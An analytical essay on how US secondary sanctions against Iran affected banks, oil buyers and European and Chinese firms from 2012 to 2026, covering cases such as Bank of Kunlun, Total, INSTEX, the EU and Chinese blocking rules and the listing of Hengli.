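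From 6 February 2013, Iran's oil money had to stay in the country that bought the oil. If Japanese refiners owed Iran $600 million for a month's oil and Iran bought $150 million of Japanese goods, the other $450 million would stay in Japan. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Sanctions Against Iran* described this as "locking up" the revenue. The rule also benefited exporters in the buyer countries, who faced less foreign competition for Iran's money. Some oil money still left the buying countries. OCCRP's *The Quiet Man in Stockholm Who Laundered China’s Oil Money for Iran* (2020) traces how a money changer in a Stockholm suburb used shell companies between 2012 and 2014 to move payments for oil that Iran had sold to China.

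### Bank of Kunlun

On 31 July 2012, a month after China received its exception, the Treasury ordered American banks to close any accounts they held for Bank of Kunlun within ten days. Kunlun had started as a credit cooperative in a remote Chinese oil town, and the state oil company CNPC controlled it. In *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012), the U.S. Treasury accused Kunlun of providing services worth hundreds of millions of dollars to more than six listed Iranian banks. In early 2012 Kunlun had moved about $100 million from the accounts of one of them, Bank Tejarat, after the United States and the EU had listed it. China's exception did not protect Kunlun because the exception applied to section 1245, while the Treasury was acting under CISADA. Elaf, the Iraqi bank sanctioned alongside Kunlun, later came off the list.

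According to Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Sanctions Lifeline*, Kunlun grew rapidly after it became China's main channel for oil payments to Iran, and it kept handling Iranian money under sanctions. Washington had already closed Kunlun's US accounts, so it could not threaten the bank with that loss again. A government can exploit this by sending a forbidden trade through one bank it is willing to see sanctioned, while its larger banks stay out of the trade and keep their dollar accounts.

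A sacrificial bank needs an owner that also has little to lose in the United States, but Kunlun's owner, CNPC, had interests in the American market. In October 2018, as renewed American sanctions approached, Kunlun told clients that it would stop accepting Iranian payments in yuan, according to The Algemeiner's *China's Bank of Kunlun to Stop Receiving Iran Payments* (2018). One explanation is that CNPC wanted to protect those interests. Chen later reported that CNPC was lobbying Beijing to move the Iranian business to smaller banks with hardly any dollar transactions.

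### Fines on European banks

European banks paid billions of dollars in penalties during these years under primary sanctions, not secondary ones. Moarefy stresses that this was true of every American enforcement action against a foreign bank, because the banks had sent Iranian payments through the United States.

In a typical case, an Iranian company might ask a bank in Paris to pay a supplier in dollars. An employee at the bank deletes the company's name from the payment message, a practice known as stripping. A bank in New York then sees only a transfer from Paris and clears a payment it should have stopped. The Paris bank has thus caused a breach of American law on American territory, so there is little dispute over extraterritorial jurisdiction.

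The London bank Standard Chartered paid New York's financial regulator $340 million in 2012. It later paid another $300 million for failing to fix its controls. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay $8.97 billion in a case that also covered Sudan and Cuba, and it had to suspend some of its dollar clearing for a year. Settlements often required banks to stay out of Iran for three to five years.

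Other banks could have kept their Iranian business legal under primary sanctions by separating it completely from their dollar operations. Many decided that the controls this required would cost more than the business was worth, and left Iran. Clawson adds that when BNP made some of its payments, it believed American regulators did not object to them, so its fine made other banks doubt whether they could rely on what officials seemed to tolerate.

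### Iran's losses and the allies' part in them

Iran's oil exports halved between 2011 and 2013. The revenue figures below are IMF estimates reported by the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2014). The figure for the whole economy comes from *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman 2015), a report for Congress. American officials gave the figure for the rial, Iran's currency, at the June 2012 briefing.

| Measure | Before | After |
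|---|---|---|
| Exports of crude oil and condensate, a light oil | 2.6 million barrels a day in 2011 | Just under 1.3 million in 2013, 1.4 million in 2014 |
| Oil and gas export revenue | $118 billion in the year to March 2012 | $63 billion the next year, then $56 billion |
| Size of the economy | Level in March 2012 | About 9% smaller by March 2014 |
| Value of the rial | Level in autumn 2011 | About 40% lower by June 2012 |

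Moarefy estimates that the rial fell by about 80% between 2010 and the summer of 2012, though estimates vary with the starting date. The revenue figures are better evidence of the sanctions' effect, because the Energy Information Administration attributes the lost revenue to lower export volumes.

The EU caused much of that fall by its own decision. On 23 January 2012 its members agreed to stop buying Iranian oil by 1 July. The Congressional Research Service (2012) linked the decision to a report by UN nuclear inspectors on possible weapons design and to the storming of the British embassy in Tehran. EU countries had bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011. If they stopped buying completely, they accounted for about 46% of the drop in Iran's exports by 2013. All the other buyers together cut their purchases by roughly a third, from about 2 million barrels a day to 1.3 million.

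American pressure explains only part of that third, too. The EU had also banned European insurers from covering tankers carrying Iranian oil, which forced Asian customers to halt imports for a time, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). In 2013 European insurers concluded that they could not cover refineries processing Iranian crude, which was a particular problem for South Korea and India. These European measures worked much like secondary sanctions, because Asian refiners lost a service they could not easily replace.

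Credit is harder to assign in the case of SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 2012 it disconnected the Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and the officials at the White House briefing credited the Europeans. The Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War*, an essay critical of the sanctions, maintains that SWIFT acted unwillingly and under American pressure. Both accounts can be true, because Washington could have pressed for a measure that European governments then made binding.

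The UN Security Council had sanctioned Iran four times by 2010, with Chinese and Russian support. A European bank that refused Iranian business therefore had its own government's approval, and *H*, the expected penalty at home for complying with Washington, was zero. Accepting much of this business would have broken European law. European compliance between 2010 and 2015 is therefore weak evidence of what firms would do if their governments objected. The large Asian buyers are a better test because their governments had not banned Iranian oil. Their banks and refiners complied with Washington, but they reduced oil purchases rather than ending them.

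### The nuclear agreements

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim nuclear agreement on 24 November 2013, which stopped the pressure on oil buyers from increasing. A report by the Senate Energy Committee quotes the American negotiator Wendy Sherman promising to hold Iran's oil exports steady at more than 60% below their 2011 level. In the final agreement of 14 July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions.

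Moarefy considers it generally accepted that the prospect of sanctions relief was decisive in bringing Iran to negotiate. Katzman writes more cautiously that sanctions "contributed to" its acceptance of the agreements. The timing gives some support to both views. Iran showed interest in new talks in January 2012, when the oil measures were imminent, and secret talks with the United States began in March 2013, after its oil revenue had almost halved in a year. Those talks started three months before Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a president more willing to negotiate, so his election cannot fully explain why Iran negotiated.

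The Canadian essay gives reasons to doubt that pressure brought Iran to negotiate. It argues that sanctions concentrated power in the Revolutionary Guards, who opposed engagement with Washington, and that the Obama administration mistook Iran's refusal to engage for a sign that the pressure was still too weak. In June 2012, when Iran's oil exports were already falling sharply, American officials complained that Iran had given no serious response to their latest proposal. Full negotiations resumed only after Rouhani's election. Iran also gained more than sanctions relief from the final agreement, which let it keep a nuclear programme within limits.

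Iran wanted sanctions relief badly enough to accept limits in return, though sanctions probably did not force the agreement by themselves. Besides the repeal of particular laws, Iran negotiated a commitment by the United States and the EU to refrain from policies specifically intended to harm the normalisation of trade with Iran. It is impossible to measure how much of the six powers' bargaining power came from secondary sanctions, because the European embargo and the UN sanctions were in force at the same time.

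### Banks after January 2016

On 16 January 2016 the United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions on Iran and removed 385 Iranian people and organisations from the SDN list. Oil exports returned to their pre-2012 levels, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2018), but most large international banks stayed away. Moarefy cites a survey by the London law firm Clyde & Co in which 85% of respondents reported a "negative risk appetite" for renewing ties with Iran.

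Primary sanctions remained in force, so banks still could not clear dollar payments for Iranian customers through New York. By one estimate, about 85% of world trade transactions were in dollars. Most of CISADA's provisions on terrorism and the Revolutionary Guards also survived. The Guards' affiliates included pension funds, credit unions and Iran's largest construction company, so a European bank financing an ordinary Iranian project might discover too late that a Guards affiliate was involved. Several banks were still bound by settlements that kept them out of Iran.

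American officials tried to encourage banks to return, but the Treasury had long refused to give legally binding assurances. In 2016 Secretary of State Kerry met bank compliance officers in London. Levey, who had led the Treasury's campaign against Iranian banking and was by then HSBC's chief legal officer, made clear that HSBC would not take part in business with Iran. He objected that Washington was promoting such business without withdrawing its earlier warnings about financial crime or saying how regulators and prosecutors would treat that business later.

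The penalties banks risked were far larger than the profits they could expect from Iranian business. A bank that expected to earn $20 million from this business and feared a $9 billion penalty, about the size of BNP's, would lose money on average if the chance of punishment exceeded roughly one in 450. Without a binding assurance, a bank could hardly be confident that its risk was lower than that.

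Oil sales needed less from these banks. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, for example, announced that it would handle Japanese refiners' payments to Iran in yen and euros. Smaller banks in Ukraine and Tunisia had already handled trade that the interim agreement permitted. But Clawson doubted that such banks could manage the volume of trade finance Iran wanted, and they could not provide long-term loans. In a January 2018 survey of executives at multinational companies active in Iran, 79% said their company had delayed plans to enter the market.

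Iran's own problems explain some of the delay. Clawson thought that corruption, a dysfunctional legal system and frequent policy changes might deter foreign businesses more than sanctions did. According to the Canadian essay, however, the lingering effects of sanctions were the largest obstacle. Clawson's explanation fits investment in a factory or an oilfield better than a bank transfer, which takes days and depends much less on Iranian courts. Fear of American penalties is a more convincing reason for the banks' delay.

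The Treasury could not fully undo the fear it had created among banks, and this reduced what Washington could offer Iran in return for its concessions. By January 2018, most Iranians in a national poll believed that the United States had not lifted all the sanctions it had agreed to lift. President Donald Trump began reimposing sanctions later that year (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the banks that had stayed away did not have to withdraw from Iran again.

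## European firms and Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal, 2018 to 2025

In July 2017 Total signed a contract to develop another part of South Pars, the gas field where it had defied Washington twenty years earlier. On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA and announced that the suspended sanctions would return. Britain, France, Germany and the EU opposed the decision and urged companies to carry on in Iran. On 16 May Total said it would leave unless Washington granted the project a waiver.

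Total's *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018) set out what the company stood to lose. American banks took part in more than 90% of the company's financing, American shareholders owned more than 30% of it, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the gas project. With so much at risk, even a small chance of punishment was enough reason to leave. In the 1990s, Total had less American business, and the US government had not threatened its banks.

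The United States had given Total a waiver in 1998, but in July 2018 it rejected waiver requests from several European governments, according to BloombergQuint's *Multinationals' Dreams of Hefty Iran Contracts Have Withered*. Total formally withdrew in August. Fortune (2018) expected Total's Chinese partner, CNPC, which already held 30%, to take the lead. This would have been a clear example of backfilling, but CNPC withdrew too, in 2019.

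### The sanctions that returned and the companies that left

OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) set out two deadlines for foreign companies to wind down their Iranian business. After 6 August they risked penalties for dealing with Iran's car industry, trading metals with Iran or making significant transactions in rials. After 4 November they also risked penalties for dealings involving Iran's oil, shipping, ports, insurance or central bank. Companies could still collect money Iran owed them for goods delivered before the deadlines, if the contract was made before 8 May. OFAC also revoked the licences for selling passenger aircraft to Iran. Airbus needed a licence because American parts make up more than 10% of its aircraft, the de minimis limit for Iran.

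Most of the large European companies began withdrawing before the deadlines. The French energy company Engie said on 18 May that it would end its engineering contracts by November. In June the carmaker PSA began closing its Iranian joint ventures, although it had about 30% of the Iranian market, according to MEED's *European firms cut back Iran presence*. The shipping line CMA CGM announced its departure on 7 July, citing the risk to its American business (The Washington Times, 2018). Siemens stopped taking Iranian orders, and the Swedish truck maker Scania reportedly cancelled those it could not deliver by mid-August. Renault first said it would stay, but announced in July that it would suspend operations.

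By September 2018 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favoured the sanctions, had looked at 232 companies and business associations with interests in Iran. Its *Foreign Investment in Iran* (2018) counted 71 that planned to leave and 19 that planned to stay. The other 142 had announced nothing, so the count cannot show how many smaller firms left. Nestlé and Lufthansa, two of the large companies that stayed, were hardly defying Washington, because the sanctions generally allowed food sales and did not necessarily affect passenger flights.

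EU trade with Iran fell by about three-quarters from 2017 to 2019. Most of the figures below come from *EU condemns Iran's bloody crackdown* (Yanatma, 2026), which uses Eurostat data. The figures for 2015 and 2018 come from a French Treasury note, *Les échanges commerciaux entre l'Union européenne et l'Iran en 2018* (DG Trésor, 2019), and the 2025 figure comes from the European Commission.

| Year | EU–Iran trade in goods | Sanctions at the time |
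|---|---|---|
| 2011 | More than €27 billion | Before the EU oil embargo |
| 2013 | €6.1 billion | EU, UN and US sanctions |
| 2015 | €7.7 billion | Last year before sanctions relief |
| 2017 | €20.7 billion | Most secondary sanctions suspended |
| 2018 | €18.4 billion | US sanctions returned from August |
| 2019 | €5.1 billion | US sanctions in force, EU opposed |
| 2024 | €4.6 billion | The same |
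| 2025 | €3.7 billion | UN sanctions returned in September |

EU trade with Iran was lower in 2019, when the EU opposed US sanctions, than in 2013, when the EU had its own embargo. Oil made up 87% of the EU's €9.5 billion of imports from Iran in 2018, so ending those purchases would explain about three-fifths of the fall in trade the next year. European exports also fell, partly because Iran had less oil money to spend, so the figures overstate how many exporters US sanctions directly deterred.

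In November 2018 the United States gave eight buyers, including Italy and Greece, waivers to keep importing Iranian oil. In *Trading with Iran via the special purpose vehicle*, the European Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Greek and Italian companies had not used them. This may be because a refinery also needs a bank, an insurer and a tanker owner that trust the waiver. On 22 April 2019 the State Department announced that it would end the waivers on 2 May to bring Iran's oil exports to zero, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* (2019). Under Obama, buyers could renew their exceptions by cutting their imports further. Once the waivers ended, they had to stop importing or risk penalties, and only Chinese refineries kept buying Iranian oil in large quantities.

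SWIFT, the payment-message network, had disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU sanctions. On 5 November 2018 it suspended some of them again, although the EU's blocking statute now forbade it to comply with the American sanctions. The United States had warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions itself. SWIFT called the step "regrettable" and said it acted for the stability of the financial system, according to a Reuters report that Radio Farda published as *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access*. It did not mention the United States, and so avoided admitting to a breach of the statute.

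In October 2020 the Treasury extended the threat of secondary sanctions to anyone dealing with any Iranian bank, with exceptions for humanitarian trade. Eineman and Caves (2021) judged in *Secondary Sanctions on the Iranian Financial Sector Create De Facto Embargo* that this came close to a worldwide embargo, because almost every sale to Iran involves an Iranian bank. About 20 Iranian financial institutions were also under separate sanctions for terrorism or weapons programmes, so a later president could easily cancel the October measure and still leave foreign banks afraid to deal with those institutions.

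### The blocking statute in court

In June 2018 the European Commission added the American sanctions that were being reimposed on Iran to the list of laws that the 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to obey, but the companies left Iran anyway. According to Lawfare, governments were unlikely to enforce the ban vigorously, because they would be punishing their own companies for avoiding ruinous American penalties. A firm's expected penalty at home for obeying the American sanctions (*H*) therefore stayed close to zero.

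The Commission authorised one German company, the securities firm Clearstream Banking, to comply with the American sanctions. Contracts offered firms another way to comply. Ryngaert (2023) explains in *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* that many contain a clause that lets one party withdraw if the United States or another listed authority sanctions the other. An English judge remarked in 2018 that there was "considerable force" in the argument that relying on such a clause would not breach the Blocking Statute, though this did not decide the case.

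The most important test of the EU blocking statute was a dispute between Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland. The United States put Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, back on its SDN list in November 2018. Telekom, which supplied the bank's telephone and internet lines, cancelled the contracts with immediate effect. The Telekom group earned about half its turnover in the United States. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open for the normal notice period. Telekom then gave normal notice, and the same court accepted that. Bank Melli appealed, and the appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether the statute applied when no American authority had ordered Telekom to act, whether the company had to prove its reasons, and whether it had to keep the customer even if half its turnover was at risk.

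The Court of Justice ruled on 21 December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even without an American order, because the threat in the American legislation can be enough to make a company comply. It also held that a company may end a contract with a listed party without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying the American sanctions, the company has to prove that it was not. Otherwise the customer would have to prove the company's motive from internal documents that it could not obtain. Ryngaert doubts that the rule will catch many companies, because they control their own records and can present almost any withdrawal as a business decision.

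The court also held that a judge may cancel the termination and so force the company to keep its customer, unless this would affect the company disproportionately. Under the ruling, as published in FRA's *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment*, the judge must weigh the aims of the statute against the probability of economic loss and "the extent of that loss". These are the same *p* and *L* that a company estimates when it decides whether to obey Washington. The exception is therefore most useful to companies under the heaviest American pressure, which are the ones the statute most needs to restrain. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had proposed no such exception, though he called the statute "a very blunt instrument".

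Even so, on 14 October 2022 the Hamburg appeal court found that Telekom had broken the statute. The court considered it proportionate to cancel the termination mainly because Telekom had never asked the Commission for permission to comply with the US sanctions. Companies in a similar position now have good reason to ask, but some may prefer not to draw attention to themselves. The case shows that an Iranian customer can raise *H* by suing, even if no government will prosecute. Lawsuits do much less to secure the investments that Iran wanted most, because a court that can order a telephone company to keep serving an existing customer would struggle to make an oil company start drilling.

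### INSTEX and the European Investment Bank

In September 2018 Britain, France and Germany announced plans for a company that would help firms trade with Iran, including in oil. They set it up in January 2019 as the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), but limited it at first to food, medicine and medical goods. American sanctions already exempted these goods, though banks were still refusing to handle payments for them.

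INSTEX was meant to let firms trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a Tehran importer, while a French company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. INSTEX records both deals and tells the French company to pay the German one. Its Iranian counterpart arranges for the medicine importer to pay the pistachio farm in rials, so both sellers are paid.

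The arrangement works only if sales in both directions are about equal. According to ECFR, in the first eleven months of 2017 the EU sold Iran €298 million of food and €851 million of medicine and medical devices, but bought only €292 million of food and €27 million of medical goods. Even if all these imports had gone through INSTEX, they would have covered only 28% of the exports. Oil would have closed the gap, and INSTEX could legally have handled it, but Erästö (2020) points out in *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions* that European banks would then have stopped cooperating. INSTEX relied on these banks to move money from European importers to European exporters, so it was still vulnerable to the threat to their American accounts.

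ECFR had suggested that tens of millions of euros of trade a year would make the first version of INSTEX a success. INSTEX completed one transaction, a German company's sale of blood-treatment equipment in March 2020. Its ten shareholder states voted to close it on 9 March 2023. Britain, France and Germany said in the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) that exporters had shown strong demand, and blamed Iran for blocking every later proposal. They had an interest in blaming Tehran, but the shortage of Iranian exports alone cannot explain why INSTEX stopped at one sale. Iran had wanted a way to sell oil and may have seen little point in helping Europe run a small channel for trade that Washington already permitted.

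The EU also made Iran eligible for loans from the European Investment Bank, but the bank considered lending there too risky and made no loans. The EU's permission did not reduce that risk, and ownership by EU member states gave the bank little protection, because it raises the money it lends by selling bonds, many of them in dollars, to investors around the world.

### Retaliation and payment plans

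Most respondents to a 2021 Commission consultation thought the blocking statute had failed. The Commission had considered rewriting it, but in December 2021 it proposed a new law instead, the anti-coercion instrument. This lets the EU retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. Retaliation can include tariffs and limits on services or investment. The instrument is more promising than the blocking statute because it puts the burden on the foreign government rather than on European companies. If Washington expected retaliation to hurt, it might be less willing to punish a European bank, which would lower *p*, the chance of punishment.

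The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect in December 2023, too late to help the companies that had left Iran. Using it requires the support of a large majority of member states. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on most European goods, and the EU negotiated a settlement without using the instrument. Since the EU did not use it to defend its whole trade with the United States, a threat to use it over a few billion euros of trade with Iran would be hard to believe.

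Plans for European payment systems have also advanced slowly. In 2019 the Atlantic Council brief argued that Washington should be alarmed to see allies building ways round its financial system. INSTEX closed in 2023. The European Central Bank's digital euro, a form of central-bank money for everyday payments, still needed legislation in 2025, when the bank set 2029 as the earliest launch date. It could reduce Europe's dependence on American card companies, but it would do little for a company trading with Iran, because the company's bank would still need dollars for its other customers.

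### Iran's uranium

American pressure was very effective at making European companies leave, but its purpose was to make Iran accept stricter limits on its nuclear programme, its missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after Trump withdrew from the deal, then began to abandon them in May 2019, days after the oil waivers ended. *Europe wants to establish a trade conduit with Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) described this as a careful escalation and said Tehran was threatening to leave the agreement altogether if Europe did not compensate it.

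The JCPOA had allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, which is suitable for power stations, and to keep a stock of 300 kilograms as a uranium compound. Iran reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. Weapons usually need about 90%, but uranium at 60% has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level. In June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the agency's measure, this was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

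Iran began breaching the deal's limits in 2019, just as Washington was tightening the pressure. It took its largest steps after Trump left office in 2021, when Chinese purchases of its oil were recovering and the pressure was weaker. Supporters of the sanctions can fairly cite weaker pressure to explain the later steps, but it does not explain the first breaches. Erästö argues that the 2015 agreement depended on an American concession, the acceptance of some enrichment in Iran, which Trump withdrew. On this view, more economic pain could not produce a better agreement, because Iran no longer had an offer it was willing to accept. The sequence of events fits her argument better than it fits the claim that pressure alone brought Iran to terms, though nobody can know what Iran would have done if everyone had stopped buying its oil.

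### Europe restores the sanctions

The UN resolution that endorsed the JCPOA allowed any member of the agreement to bring back the old UN sanctions by reporting a serious Iranian breach. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The Trump administration tried to use this procedure in 2020, but Britain, France and Germany refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the agreement. The three governments used the procedure on 28 August 2025, before it was due to expire in October. The UN sanctions returned a month later, and the EU restored its own, including its ban on Iranian oil. Russia and China rejected the move.

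European governments could therefore resist Washington in 2020, although their companies had already given in. The threat to dollar accounts had swayed companies within weeks, but it gave governments no reason to end an agreement they still hoped to save. By 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% and had restricted inspections. It had also supplied Russia with drones for use against Ukraine. Since 2022 the EU had been adding sanctions over the drones and Iran's repression of protesters, and Ryngaert suggests that these sanctions had already made it politically awkward to strengthen the blocking statute. European interests explain the change of policy better than US pressure does.

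American pressure had nevertheless left Europe with less trade to lose from the decision. In 2017 new sanctions would have threatened €20.7 billion of trade and the plans of Total, PSA and Siemens. By 2024 Iran bought about 0.1% of the EU's exports, and few large companies had a reason to lobby for that trade. Germany, Iran's largest European trading partner, sold it only €963 million of goods in 2025, according to Euronews (2026).

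In August 2026 the Treasury began a new campaign against Iran. It imposed sanctions on nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and extended its threat of sanctions against foreigners to five more sectors, including aviation and digital assets. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a G20 meeting that the EU had officially signalled its support. The EU was under some pressure, because American officials were also warning governments that Washington would act alone if they did not shut down Iranian business by set dates. But the EU had restored its own oil and banking sanctions eleven months earlier, so backing the campaign required it to give up little more.

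## Chinese refineries and banks that handle Iranian oil, 2019 to 2026

Large European companies left Iran in 2018 although their governments had urged them to stay. Chinese refineries kept buying Iranian oil and were Iran's only large customers once Washington ended its waivers in May 2019. China took about a fifth of Iran's oil exports in 2011. By April 2026 it was taking around 90%, according to OFAC's alert to banks, *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026).

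Estimates of Iran's oil exports differ because the tankers hide their movements. Exports fell well below 1 million barrels a day in 2020, then rose each year to roughly 1.5 million in 2024. Brooks (2026), in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, puts them at around 2 million just before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran had therefore recovered most of its 2011 volume of 2.6 million barrels a day while still under American oil sanctions.

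### How the oil reaches China

The main buyers are independent refineries, known in the oil trade as teapots, most of them in the eastern province of Shandong. China's three big state oil companies have extensive ties to Western banks and have avoided Iranian crude, according to 信報財經新聞's *美國難阻中國「茶壺」煉油廠購買伊朗石油* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report that draws on the New York Times. The teapots buy Iranian crude at a steep discount and sell the petrol and diesel inside China. Many have almost no foreign business, and outsiders believe they pay for most of the oil in yuan or cryptocurrency. They resemble the small refinery in the invented example near the start, which had more to gain from discounted crude than to lose from American punishment.

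A cargo usually changes ships on the way. An old tanker loads in Iran and broadcasts false location data or the identity of a scrapped ship. Off Malaysia, it pumps the oil into a second tanker. Traders may mix in crude from elsewhere or forge documents that call the cargo a "Malaysian blend". The refinery deals with a broker, typically an Asian company that describes its business only vaguely, and pays into a front company's bank account. Chinese customs last recorded an official shipment from Iran several years ago.

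These disguises also help the banks, because a banker holding papers for Malaysian oil can claim not to have known it was Iranian. OFAC described the tricks in detail in its alert, which makes that claim less believable. It also disputed that the teapots are beyond American reach, saying they had made dollar payments through the US financial system and bought American technology.

The sanctions still cost Iran money, since a seller with one large customer has to accept a poor price. If the discount were $10 a barrel on 1.2 million barrels a day, Iran would lose about $4.4 billion a year, and Chinese buyers would gain most of it.

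### From small refineries to Hengli

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a return to "maximum pressure" on Iran. OFAC added the first teapot refinery to its SDN list the next month and had listed four by early 2026. Over the same period, it sanctioned more than 1,000 people, companies, ships and aircraft linked to Iran. Iran's oil exports just before the war suggest these listings had done little to reduce the volume of trade.

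On 24 April 2026 OFAC listed a much larger company, Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), which runs a modern refining and chemicals complex in north-eastern China. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet* called Hengli China's second-largest teapot and accused it of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. It said that three sanctioned tankers alone had brought Hengli more than 5 million barrels, and that since 2023 Hengli had received shipments overseen by Sepehr Energy, which sells oil for Iran's armed forces. According to Caixin's *China Counters U.S. Sanctions on Refineries With Blocking Order* (2026), Hengli denied trading with Iran and said it had no American assets and paid for its crude in yuan.

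A freeze on US assets has little effect on a company that has none, but Hengli does need banks. Bloomberg's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) reported that Hengli's parent company had said it expected 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit for the whole group in 2026. China's four largest banks, all state-controlled, had each lent to Hengli as recently as 2018, and they have a great deal of dollar business to lose.

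Four days after listing Hengli, OFAC issued an alert warning foreign banks that they risked sanctions for certain dealings with the five listed refineries. It told banks to review carefully any transaction with a Chinese teapot, particularly in Shandong, and suggested that they warn their correspondents in China and ask customers for contracts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had written to two Chinese banks, which he did not name, about the risk of secondary sanctions.

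### China's blocking order and Decree 835

On 2 May China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited anyone from recognising, enforcing or complying with the US sanctions on the five refineries. It was the first order under the ministry's 2021 blocking rules. The order did not cover the tankers and port companies that OFAC had sanctioned for the same trade. It also appears not to cover US primary sanctions, according to a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026). A bank in New York could still refuse a payment to Hengli without breaching the order.

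The order binds Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. Lawyers disagree about whether it also binds foreigners living in China. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the rules as excluding them, so an American company's Shanghai subsidiary would have to obey but its American manager would not. Debevoise, another law firm, reads the rules as covering foreign residents in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

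A Chinese company can ask the ministry for permission to comply with the American sanctions, and the ministry has 30 days to decide. A company that complies without permission risks a warning, an order to correct its conduct and a fine of unspecified size. The refineries can also sue anyone whose compliance causes them losses, including foreign companies that the order does not bind directly.

As in Europe, enforcement depends partly on why a company stopped trading. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese lawyer, advises that a company may normally end a contract that the sanctions have made impossible to carry out, but warns against being "over-obedient" and refusing business that the company could have done. A trader is probably safe if it drops Hengli because its only bank will not process the payment, but may not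 be if it does so as a precaution.

China also has a broader instrument that it has not used for the refineries. On 13 April 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Decree 835, which has 20 articles against what China considers unlawful extraterritorial measures. The table draws on the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* and an explanation by the law firm Reed Smith.

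| Article | What it provides | Consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Officials identify a foreign measure as improper, after which no person or organisation may carry it out or assist | The ban can cover foreigners, but only Chinese citizens and organisations may apply for an exemption |
| 8 | A "malicious entity list" of foreigners who promote or help carry out such measures | A listed company may face frozen assets, fines, and bans on trade, investment and dealings with Chinese partners |
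| 12 and 13 | Officials may inspect premises, copy records, summon companies and order a named party to stop complying | Officials can look for evidence of motive themselves |
| 14 | Chinese citizens and organisations may sue whoever carries out or assists the measure | A refused customer can claim damages |
| 17 | Penalties for disobeying orders or countermeasures | A company may lose access to public contracts, trade and cross-border data |

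The malicious entity list goes well beyond the European blocking statute, which threatens companies with national penalties and lawsuits. Article 8 allows China to shut a foreign bank out of its market for complying with US restrictions. Like American secondary sanctions, this makes access to a large market depend on how a foreign firm behaves elsewhere. Article 8 also covers organisations that a company on the list controls or helped to set up.

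China chose the narrower 2021 rules for the refineries' case, which suggests some caution. It first used Decree 835 on 15 May, against a European investigation into whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies. The second use, on 19 August, also concerned European subsidy investigations, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*.

### A bank between the two laws

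Stephenson Harwood gives the example of a Singaporean bank that refuses to honour a letter of credit involving Hengli. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller once it receives the shipping documents. Suppose Hengli sells chemicals to a Singaporean buyer whose bank issues a letter of credit, and OFAC then lists Hengli. If the bank pays in dollars through New York, it risks a penalty for causing an American bank to break primary sanctions. If it pays in yuan, it avoids New York but risks secondary sanctions. If it refuses to pay, Hengli can sue in China and try to collect from the bank's property there.

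Under the formula used for earlier cases, a firm complies with Washington when *p* × *L* exceeds *B* + *H*. Suppose the bank's fee (*B*) is $250,000 and it sees a 60% chance that a Chinese court would order it to pay the full $50 million for refusing Hengli, which makes the expected penalty (*H*) $30 million. If losing its American accounts would cost $5 billion (*L*), the bank will refuse Hengli whenever it puts the chance of American punishment (*p*) above about 0.6%.

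If there is also a 20% chance that Beijing puts the bank on the malicious entity list and the bank loses a Chinese business worth $2 billion, *H* rises to $430 million, and the bank will refuse Hengli only if it puts the chance of American punishment above about 8.6%. A bank with a large Chinese business therefore has much more to fear from the list than from the lawsuit. Washington also tried to raise *p*. In early May Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that anyone who obeyed China's order, including foreign banks, risked secondary sanctions.

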